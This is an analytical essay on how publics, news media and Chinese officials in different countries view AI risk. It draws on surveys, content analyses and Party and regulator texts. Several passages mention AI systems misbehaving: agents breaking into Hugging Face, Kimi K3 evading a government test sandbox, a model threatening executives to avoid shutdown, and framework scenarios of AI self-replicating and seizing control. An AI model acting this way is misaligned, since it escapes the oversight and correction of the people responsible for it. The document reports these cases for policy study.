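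The researchers recruited participants through personal networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey on to friends, colleagues and relatives. Both samples were young and highly educated, and the Chinese sample had a much larger share of women. The two groups did not differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI. The survey did not measure participants' cultural values, so it compares nationalities but cannot identify what causes the differences between them. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in the Chinese government may be part of the explanation, but they did not measure that trust either.

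### Tests across 20 countries or more

Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries for *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they feared AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. India's high score matches GlobeScan's result for young Indians, but both surveys relied on people who answer questionnaires online.

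To test whether chance could produce such gaps, Dong and colleagues built 20 artificial countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample. The variance between the artificial countries' averages was between 1 and 4, depending on the occupation, compared with 13 to 37 for the real countries. The real differences are far too large to be accidents of sampling, although national habits in using rating scales could still contribute to them.

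The researchers then checked whether fear was related to five of Hofstede's dimensions, including individualism, or to GDP, religiosity, the rule of law or a country's progress in AI. They found no significant correlation for any occupation. This counts equally against simple cultural and simple economic explanations, but does not rule them out. With 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the test could miss a moderate relationship. The five dimensions also left out uncertainty avoidance, the one most obviously connected to fear of a new technology.

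Participants rated how much each occupation required eight traits, such as warmth and fairness, and how far AI could ever have them. These ratings explained fear better than the previous explanation did. People were less afraid when they thought AI could match more of the required traits. This explained 40% of the variation in average fear for each country and occupation, but 0.4% of the variation across individuals.

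The contrast between those two figures shows that national averages can be misleading about individuals. Averaging 500 people cancels out most of their personal differences, so a factor that predicts very little about any one person's fear can still correlate closely with the averages. Inferring individuals' motives from such averages is an example of the ecological fallacy.

A relationship can even run in opposite directions among individuals and among groups of countries. Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a World Values Survey question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Overall, believing that science and technology make the world better was the best predictor of a favourable answer. Yet this belief was weakest in a group of four countries (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) where 65.7% of those who gave an opinion thought AI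 was good, compared with 61.0% in a more secular group of ten countries that included the United States, Japan and Sweden. Someone who saw only these averages might wrongly conclude that doubts about science make people like AI.

Unusually many people in the four countries, particularly in Indonesia and Egypt, also gave no opinion because they had not heard of AI, so the favourable share describes a more select group than elsewhere. Within these countries, the relationship between faith in science and views of AI was too uncertain to tell whether it was positive or negative. A statistical model that Flanders and Nungsari trained on the other 23 countries did little better than guessing when it predicted answers in each of these four.

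They also sorted respondents into 11 types by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49% in one group of religious traditionalists to 62% in a group of secular individualists. But three other religious groups were above 60%, and a highly secular and liberal group was at 54%, so support for AI evidently does not rise steadily from traditional to secular groups. Respondents' types explained just 0.7% of the variation in answers.

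In *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, Rice and Wu (2025) analysed interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted from December 2019 to March 2020, well before ChatGPT. The share who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43.4% to 84.5% across the economies. The economy people lived in explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in their opinions, and that includes any effect of wealth, politics and history as well as culture.

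Nationality explains such a small percentage of the variation, despite the 41-point range, because people within each country disagree a great deal. Even if the survey had covered only the two economies at the extremes, in equal numbers, nationality would have explained about 18% of the variation. National differences can still matter a lot for policy, since a government with 84% of the public in favor of AI is in a very different position from one with 43%.

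### Age, income and trust

Countries also differ in the age and education of their populations. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that younger and better-educated people tend to be more optimistic about AI, a pattern that researchers have found in several countries. This can create national differences even if culture has no effect. Suppose that 60% of young people and 30% of old people in every country are optimistic about AI. Then 51% of people will be optimistic in a country where 70% are young (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30), compared with 42% in a country where 40% are young.

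That nine-point gap is the 30-point difference between young and old multiplied by the difference in the share of young people (0.3). By the same calculation, age could not explain the full range that Rice and Wu found, because even a country made up entirely of young people and one made up entirely of old people would differ by only 30 points. GlobeScan compared people of a single generation and still found about three times as much strong concern in India and the United States as in China.

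National income does not consistently predict attitudes toward AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found more trust in AI in emerging economies, but Dong and colleagues found no significant relationship between GDP and fear. They did not test economic growth, which may matter more. People whose lives have improved quickly alongside new technology have reason to expect further improvement from AI, even if they are still fairly poor.

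Trust in government may be associated with either a more or a less favourable view of AI. Brauner and colleagues cite several studies in which people who trusted their government more also viewed AI more favourably. In Flanders and Nungsari's model, however, confidence in government could count towards an unfavourable view once the model accounted for people's other answers. They suggest that people might welcome AI either because they believe good institutions will manage it well or because they hope it will replace bad ones. They could not distinguish between these reasons using their survey.

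Experience with AI is hard to interpret as a cause of attitudes toward it because people who like AI are more likely to use it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, though, heavy and light users did not differ in how humanlike they found the chatbot. Exposure to job loss has had less attention in these studies. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that people's expectations of being replaced by AI might affect what they want from it, but did not ask about those expectations.

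### China's layoffs and the "last bus"

An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that job loss is central to understanding China's apparent enthusiasm for AI. In the 1990s the Chinese government exposed state enterprises to market competition, and more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. Many also lost the housing, medical care and childcare that their work units had provided. Officials presented the change as inevitable. Help was often inadequate, and many people came to believe that those who failed to find new work had only themselves to blame.

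According to the essay, the lesson was that nobody could stop such a change and the only safe response was to adapt before others did. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality, a fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good. It drove people to learn English around 2000 and coding in the late 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have the AI agent OpenClaw installed, despite official security warnings.

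If this is right, polls exaggerate how relaxed Chinese people are about AI. Someone who expects AI to take jobs may still call it beneficial, and may hurry to use it for that reason. The essay cites figures that 95% of Chinese respondents are willing to accept AI and 49% believe it will replace jobs. Theories about individualism or the self do not obviously predict that combination.

The essay supports its case with history, fieldwork and song lyrics, but does not test it against other explanations. A test could compare the north-east, where the layoffs were concentrated, with the Pearl River Delta in the south, which boomed at the time. If the explanation is right, fear should play a larger part in older people's acceptance of AI in the north-east than among people of the same age in the delta. The essay says the mentality has since spread across regions and classes, which would make a regional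 difference harder to detect. The explanation is also hard to classify as political or cultural, since a government policy would have produced a habit of mind that people then passed on.

### Which cultural claims hold up

The best-supported claim is only that Chinese people are, on average, more open than Americans to a social relationship with AI. Two research teams found this using different questions. In one study, the difference remained after controlling for age, income and familiarity with AI, and in the other, anthropomorphism helped to explain it. The evidence for Japan is more mixed.

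There is only weak evidence that the same cultural difference makes Chinese people less afraid of losing control of AI. Ge and colleagues found only a small gap in the desire for control, and the much larger gap in the German comparison depends on a handful of answers. Broader cultural explanations have even less support. Individualism did not significantly predict fear across 20 countries, and neither religious nor secular values are reliably associated with a favourable view of AI.

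Uncertainty avoidance could still plausibly explain why people in some countries want more regulation. But the examples in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* are all European Union countries, where people may have come to expect strict rules because they live under them.

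## What news media and online posts say about AI risk

News articles and online posts show what people say about AI when no pollster has chosen the question. Researchers study them through content analysis, which means sorting many texts into categories by fixed rules and counting the texts in each. They usually collect texts by searching for a list of words, and they define categories such as "job losses" or "misinformation". People or a language model then sort the texts using those definitions. To check the sorting, researchers compare two people's decisions on the same texts, or a model's decisions with a person's.

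The share of AI news coverage that mentions existential risk depends heavily on which articles are counted. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries. They found existential risk in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that described some harm. That is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the whole collection.

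Neither figure measures how many journalists or readers believe that AI could cause extinction. An article may report a warning to mock it, and editors favour whatever is new or comes from someone famous. The media-monitoring company Carma compared 12,000 articles from 2025 with a survey of 6,300 people in 19 markets. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, 57% of the coverage was positive, and in most markets it overstated public excitement. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and also the most positive.

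### AI harms in the news of six countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for coverage from January 2022 to October 2024 using 40 AI-related terms. They found 921,057 links, of which 178,172 were to recognised news sites. They could retrieve the text of only 31,252 articles because the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

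GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out 20,935 articles that described a good or bad effect of AI. It listed 36,793 separate harms in 12,385 of them and assigned each harm to one of the seven categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. The researchers categorised 300 harms by hand to check the model, which scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The table shows how many of the articles that reported a harm mentioned each of four categories. One article could count in several.

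| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Britain | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

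The differences between countries were statistically significant for every category except privacy and security, but they did not follow national wealth. South African and American outlets both reported socioeconomic harm more often than malicious use, while outlets in the other four countries did the reverse. India and South Africa, the two poorest of the six, were almost 16 points apart on socioeconomic harm. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the importance of social justice in African countries may explain the South African figure, but they did not test this. The category also combines lost jobs, inequality, cultural effects and environmental damage, so the total does not show which of these topics South African journalists wrote about most.

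A news outlet's politics can affect which AI risks it mentions as much as its country does. In the United States, 25.7% of articles from right-wing sites mentioned socioeconomic harm, compared with 40.2% from centre-right sites. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing sites, 12 points above the American average. The six countries differ from one another by less than 8 points in how often their articles mention malicious use.

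Right-wing and left-wing sites also raised different complaints within the same category of risk. Under discrimination, right-wing sites reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing sites reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Under failures of AI systems, left-wing sites wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-wing sites wrote about extinction and loss of control.

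National averages therefore depend partly on which outlets the researchers could reach. American outlets supplied 7,893 of the 12,385 articles, and the rest came from 36 sites in the other five countries. The sample leaves out most newspapers that charge readers and everything in Hindi, Tamil, Zulu or Afrikaans. The English-language press in India and South Africa reaches only part of each country's population.

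A study's categories affect how prominent loss of control appears. In their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues counted it under existential risk, which appeared in 9.0% of harm-reporting articles in both Europe and the Middle East and was least common in Africa. The coding in that study was less reliable, with an average score of 0.60, although GPT-4o detected existential risk fairly well. The six-country study grouped loss of control with more ordinary failures, and that category reached 20.0% in the United States and 21.4% in Israel. These higher figures don't show greater fear, because the category also includes reports of unreliable chatbots.

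### Caution in North American news

Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared coverage in 12 countries, including some in the Global South, and found North American news relatively negative about AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked whether the negativity had much to do with AI. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles from the same search that were not mainly about AI.

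Researchers used two language models to state the moral of each story and reduce it to a few keywords. "Greed", "exploitation" and "skepticism" were unusually common in North American stories about AI, while "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more common elsewhere. The researchers estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But 40.8% of the North American comparison articles were negative, so American and Canadian journalists apparently wrote less negatively about AI than about their other subjects.

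North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman controlled for each article's tone. They conclude that most of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

Adjusting for tone probably removes too much, including some of the concern the study was meant to measure. Under the published instructions, the models assessed how each story portrayed AI, and a story that warns about AI will nearly always portray it negatively. The comparison articles are better evidence of a general habit, though some of them mentioned AI in passing.

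After the adjustment, Middle Eastern outlets were about as likely as North American ones to draw a cautionary moral. The odds remained about 35% lower for Chinese outlets and 21% lower for Indian ones. The Chinese outlets were *China Daily* and the Hong Kong-based *South China Morning Post*, which publish in English and are a poor guide to what most people in China read.

These results also show that news coverage can be only weakly related to public opinion. The share of AI articles that were negative differed by less than two percentage points between the Indian and Chinese outlets, but young Indians were far more alarmed than young Chinese people in GlobeScan's survey.

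Research on coverage in other languages is patchier. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from 2020 to 2023, which found their reporting more critical than earlier researchers had assumed. *From industry hype to emerging criticism* (2026) examined nearly 7,000 articles from four Chilean newspapers and found that industry and technology topics were prominent. The Chilean articles go back to 2008, long before chatbots became a public issue, so this finding is not evidence that Chilean journalists are less critical than Brazilian ones.

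Bárbara Mota compared six newspapers from the Global North with six from the Global South, using 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026), the southern newspapers placed more hope in AI, especially as a way to reduce technological dependence and speed up development. Rivalry between the United States and China was one of the main storylines. Coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

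### Who joined the argument about ChatGPT

Social media include people newspapers rarely quote, but only those who choose to post. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its launch in November 2022. A language model classified each tweet's attitude and inferred users' countries and occupations from their profiles. About half of the tweets were neutral and 31% were positive.

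People in programming jobs joined the discussion early. People whose jobs involve a lot of writing joined later and were less often positive. In December 2022, for example, many writers and artists reacted angrily to a man who had used AI tools to make a children's book. The discussion became less favourable over time. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to sceptics joining, not to early users changing their minds.

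They also tested three of Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Users from more individualistic countries were more negative, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Users from countries with high uncertainty avoidance were less often positive. Power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, made no significant difference.

The effect of individualism was modest. Between two countries 50 points apart on Hofstede's 100-point scale, the odds of a negative tweet over a neutral one would differ by about a third. The model did not control for national income, and rich countries tend to score high on individualism, so wealth could explain the effect. Individualism also does not explain why the discussion became more negative, since users from individualistic countries joined early. The change in occupations fits that shift better.

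### Chinese readers of Western warnings

China blocks Twitter, so online discussion there needs separate study. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), by a fellow at GovAI, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays. All four predict superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years.

- "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for a huge American government project to stay ahead. It drew 13 Chinese articles.
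- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter one another from building such a system. It drew six.
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines a race between the United States and China. It drew more than 20.
- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, surveys the dangers of powerful AI and describes the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. It also drew more than 20.

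Most of the articles and posts had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The largest audiences were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads about "AI 2027" had nearly 200,000 views and threads about Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000. The study estimates that Chinese coverage of each essay probably reached more than a million readers. Much of the best coverage came from technology accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging and publishing app. State-affiliated bodies paid less attention, though The Paper, a state news outlet, covered both essays.

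The study classed 85% of the sources as neutral because they took no position on the essay's content. That percentage is not enough to support the study's description of the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", since a writer can summarise an argument faithfully without believing it. Some readers were clearly alarmed. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while their car goes over a cliff. But the study began with sources that had chosen to discuss these essays, so it cannot show how common such alarm is in China. Even a million readers, though a large audience for an essay on AI safety, are a tiny share of the Chinese public.

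Rivalry between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that kept his general warnings about authoritarian misuse but left out the paragraph singling out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm's translation referred to "large state entities" instead of the Party, and the WeChat account AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" that omitted every event involving China.

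### Why some criticism is missing in China

State orders, self-censorship and a lack of audience interest could each keep criticism of AI out of Chinese media. They explain different omissions.

There is little sign of a general ban in China on discussing catastrophic risk. All four essays were freely accessible in mainland China, and some sources openly discussed the passages about China. In September 2026 the state newspaper *Global Times* reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that Chinese sceptics also write about safety, exaggerated promises and effects on workers.

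Chinese authorities do intervene in particular cases. When the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie played Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2017, a censorship notice banned all websites from streaming the match live, according to Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute in Washington. That order covered a single event and doesn't show what the rules on AI risk are today.

More recently, The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that crashes involving self-driving vehicles attracted wide attention online before censors removed posts about them. The article does not establish whether officials ordered the removals or platforms acted on their own. It offers weaker evidence that complaints about job losses were censored. State media compared taxi drivers' fears of losing work to the Luddite movement, the English textile workers who destroyed machines in the 1810s. Such ridicule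 may discourage complaints, but it does not prove that anyone deleted them. China also bans independent trade unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West, so workers' worries may never become an organised campaign that journalists could cover.

Self-censorship is the best explanation for the cuts to the four essays. AI Frontiers reaches the same view, because a state instruction should have produced more uniform omissions. It adds that Chinese readers may care more about new technology than about geopolitics, which could explain why "Superintelligence Strategy" got so little coverage. However, readers' lack of interest does not explain why a translator would replace the Party's name with "large state entities", which makes the sentence safer to publish but no shorter or livelier. Self-censorship is still connected to state control, because editors make such changes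 with officials' possible reaction in mind.

Lack of interest may explain more about ordinary conversation. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China find doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, told The New York Times that people were already finding AI useful, while unemployment and inequality still felt far away. Lack of interest fits the optimism in Chinese surveys, but it cannot explain why the crash posts disappeared, since they had attracted attention before censors removed them.

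People in China complain publicly about some harms. A feminist group drew attention to sexual deepfake tutorials that circulated openly on Chinese social media, and the head of a leading video game company warned that AI video tools would test copyright law.

Two comparisons would help separate the explanations. Researchers could save posts about AI as they appear and check which ones later vanish, which would help distinguish deletion from a lack of interest. They could also examine how Chinese-language outlets in Taiwan or Singapore covered the same four essays. If those outlets kept the passages about the Communist Party, it would be hard to attribute the mainland cuts to readers' tastes.

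## Chinese leaders' speeches, Party journals and state media

Chinese officials' writing on AI risk has become more alarming. In 2017 the government promised "controllable" AI. In November 2026 the Communist Party's main theoretical journal published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. Throughout those years the government also pushed AI into as much of the economy as it could.

### How much weight each text carries

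| Text | Where it comes from | What it can signal | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech by Xi Jinping | China's president and Party leader | Which concerns officials now have to take into account | Short and abstract, so people read a lot into single phrases |
| Safety framework | Experts working under the internet regulator | How specialists classify risks, and which technical standards may follow | Not binding |
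| *Qiushi* | The Party leadership's journal of theory | How the Party wants officials to understand a subject | Its website also carries looser commentary |
| *People's Daily* | The Party leadership's newspaper | What a wide readership should take seriously | Also prints experts' personal opinions |
| *Global Times* | A commercial tabloid in the *People's Daily* group | How nationalist commentators answer foreigners | A poor guide to policy |

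Outsiders often see little of the highest-ranking texts. Before 2026, Xi's fullest remarks on AI came in closed study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, and it released only summaries of them. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes this in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project.

A framework has less authority, but companies have reason to follow it. In CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television feature on upgraded AI safety rules, legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the framework a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies.

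*为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026) is a conversation in *People's Daily* about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. Peng Fei is one of the newspaper's commentators, and Zeng Yi is a scientist who has warned of human extinction. The conversation's prominent place in the Party press shows that the subject is respectable in China, but it doesn't commit the leadership to Zeng's views.

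### From "controllable" AI to a struggle for control

The Chinese government's 2017 national AI plan called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. The Chinese word for controllable, *kekong* (可控), has recurred in AI policy since. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A factory manager who buys Chinese chips because Washington could cut off American ones is making her factory more *kekong* in the last sense, though her concern is supply rather than AI disobeying people.

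In September 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework added the idea of AI resisting people to the regulator's texts, listing a risk that AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

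TC260 gave little prominence to the startling scenario of an AI system that copies itself. It listed the scenario last under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education. It recommended two measures for ethical risks, neither designed for a system that copies itself: filtering data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in important sectors.

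TC260 also used "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, to describe AI going wrong after misuse or an attack, in areas such as driving or medical diagnosis. So an official who uses the phrase could mean either danger.

TC260 made the takeover scenario more specific in a new version of its framework in September 2025. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the new version described a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might gather resources, replicate and seek power. TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's general principles.

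Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that TC260 wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

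### Xi's speech in July 2026

Xi's public comments changed later than the regulator's. On 8 July 2026 he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from what might go wrong to what was going wrong. Nine days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he gave his first known AI-specific warning about loss of control.

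In *Full text*, the official English version of that speech, Xi (2026) called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for AI to always remain under human control. He also asked countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. Arcesati suggests that the distinction between inherent and secondary risks might indicate concern about safety flaws in model design.

Xi's labels are weak evidence of that concern, because they match the regulator's existing vocabulary. In 2024 TC260 already had a class of "inherent" risks, which included biased algorithms, poisoned data and foreign export restrictions on chips. Wen says the 2025 version added secondary risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics. TC260 had originally listed the takeover scenario under ethics, so it may count as a secondary risk rather than an inherent one. Xi's choice of words suggests that the specialists' work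 had reached the top of the Party, but it is little evidence of which danger worries him.

His sentence about forestalling loss of control is better evidence, though it came near the end of a mostly optimistic speech. The English summary in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) omitted it and kept the more general promise of human control. But MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American advocacy group, listed it first among encouraging Chinese statements.

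Of Xi's four main points, the first was about innovation and the second was about security. He praised the smart devices in countless Chinese homes and valued the core industries of the "smart economy" at more than 1 trillion yuan. He said China's task was to make sure that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". Three years earlier Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, had told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that humanity needed to be able to press a stop button.

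TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, soon after Xi's speech, opens with a sentence from it. The preface goes further than Xi did, describing AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI and progress accelerates. The committee called for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress would exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

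A new appendix covers AI agents. Wen explained on state television that their actions now affect the physical world. Even so, promoting AI innovation remained TC260's first priority.

### The *Qiushi* warning about human survival

The starkest wording came in November, in Qing's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, a *Qiushi* essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of AI progress, Qing wrote, AI might develop goals that differed from what humans expected and might even threaten human survival. This describes misalignment, in which the system itself pursues the wrong goals, even without a hacker or a careless user.

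The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Just before it, Qing discusses deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The next paragraph is about inequality and cites World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture investment in the industry. Qing later repeats that AI must stay under human control. But Qing would start with projects in weather warnings, public health, disaster relief and everyday services, because countries can agree on them more easily, though these projects would do little about an intelligence explosion.

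On 27 November, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) reissued the part of the essay that sets out the challenges, with the sentence about human survival unchanged. The editors had nearly two weeks to reconsider that sentence, so it probably wasn't a mistake.

An earlier commentary on the journal's website combined a similar warning with enthusiasm for AI. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, asked who should take the blame if AI escapes control. Writing in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Zhong compared the agents to a student who bursts out of an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers. The commentary cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will completely escape control, and the objection of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines.

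Zhong treats the danger as real but writes that people must never respond by refusing to develop or use AI. Zhong also blames the break-in on America's market-led approach, arguing that it pays too little attention to safety. That argument looked weaker in August, when the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times.

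### Growth, political stability and foreign models

In August 2025 China's cabinet issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI throughout society. The 2026 report *人工智能安全治理研究报告* from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, describes the hoped-for result as a flywheel, in which innovation leads to more use and more use leads to further innovation. CAICT wants safety built into this cycle and does not propose slowing it down.

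A CAICT report from November 2025, summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, scored risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control a "medium-low" priority because, though extremely severe, it was unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they were less severe but already likely. The break-in at Hugging Face and the Kimi K3 test came months later, and CAICT might well give loss of control a higher score today.

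Chinese officials also worry about what AI might say. According to Sheehan and Singer, China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. TC260's 2024 framework lists "ideological security" among the things AI-generated content could threaten. Foreign training data adds to this concern. The computer scientist Gao Wen has said that Chinese data makes up only 1.3% of the data used worldwide for large models. The Ministry of State Security has warned that "poisoned data" could mislead public opinion, the Jamestown Foundation reports.

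Foreign models are also a security concern. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He fears that an enemy could use a powerful model against China, which could happen even if the model obeyed its user perfectly. The same month, *Global Times* dismissed Anthropic's appeal for slower development as a "Cold War" tactic. China's government can therefore take the power of American AI seriously while distrusting American proposals to restrain it.

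### Scientists who fear extinction and sceptics of the boom

Some Chinese scientists warned of extinction well before the Party's journal did. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short and long term, and that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. In 2024 he said such a system might see humans as humans see ants. The computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and cited a model that sent threatening emails to executives to avoid being shut down.

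Other leading scientists are harder to classify. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He later argued that people should build stronger defences instead of making AI less powerful, but his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

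Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to control even without superintelligence. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress such problems.

Scientists generally avoid contradicting Party policy in public, and some may repeat messages they have been asked to promote. But they have more freedom before the leadership settles on a position, which is when Zeng, Huang and Zhang first spoke about these risks. Their early warnings are therefore better evidence of their own views than similar statements made after Xi's speech. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting the cabinet suspend particular high-risk AI technologies, with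 strict conditions to prevent abuse.

China's sceptics of the AI boom suspect that AI will achieve too little for the money spent on it. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, has warned that local governments are creating overcapacity by blindly supporting emerging industries. Xi Jinping asked in July 2025 whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the internet regulator, has said that large models are overhyped and still far from being real production tools.

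The doubts about what models can do date from 2025 or earlier and now look outdated. Wen notes that since the end of 2025 AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The doubts about waste remain more convincing, because a capable model does not make a redundant data centre useful. More capable AI also strengthens the concern about workers. The labour economist Cai Fang argues that the gains from technological progress do not trickle down into employment.

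### Why the official warnings have grown

There is good evidence that some officials are genuinely concerned about misaligned AI. Self-replication and diverging goals are oddly specific dangers to mention if the only aim is political order. TC260 released its frameworks at a domestic cybersecurity event, and Sheehan and Singer conclude that the 2025 version was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, under which developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

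Officials may also have a broader idea of control. Arcesati points to an essay published in the Party's top theory journal the day before Xi's speech, which seemed to treat preserving human judgment and power as part of control. Sheehan and Singer add that AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. The fear of losing political control is compatible with the fear of losing human control over AI, because a government that seldom tolerates independent organisations also has reason to oppose AI that acts independently. But a desire for political control alone does not explain why the newest wording mentions an intelligence explosion.

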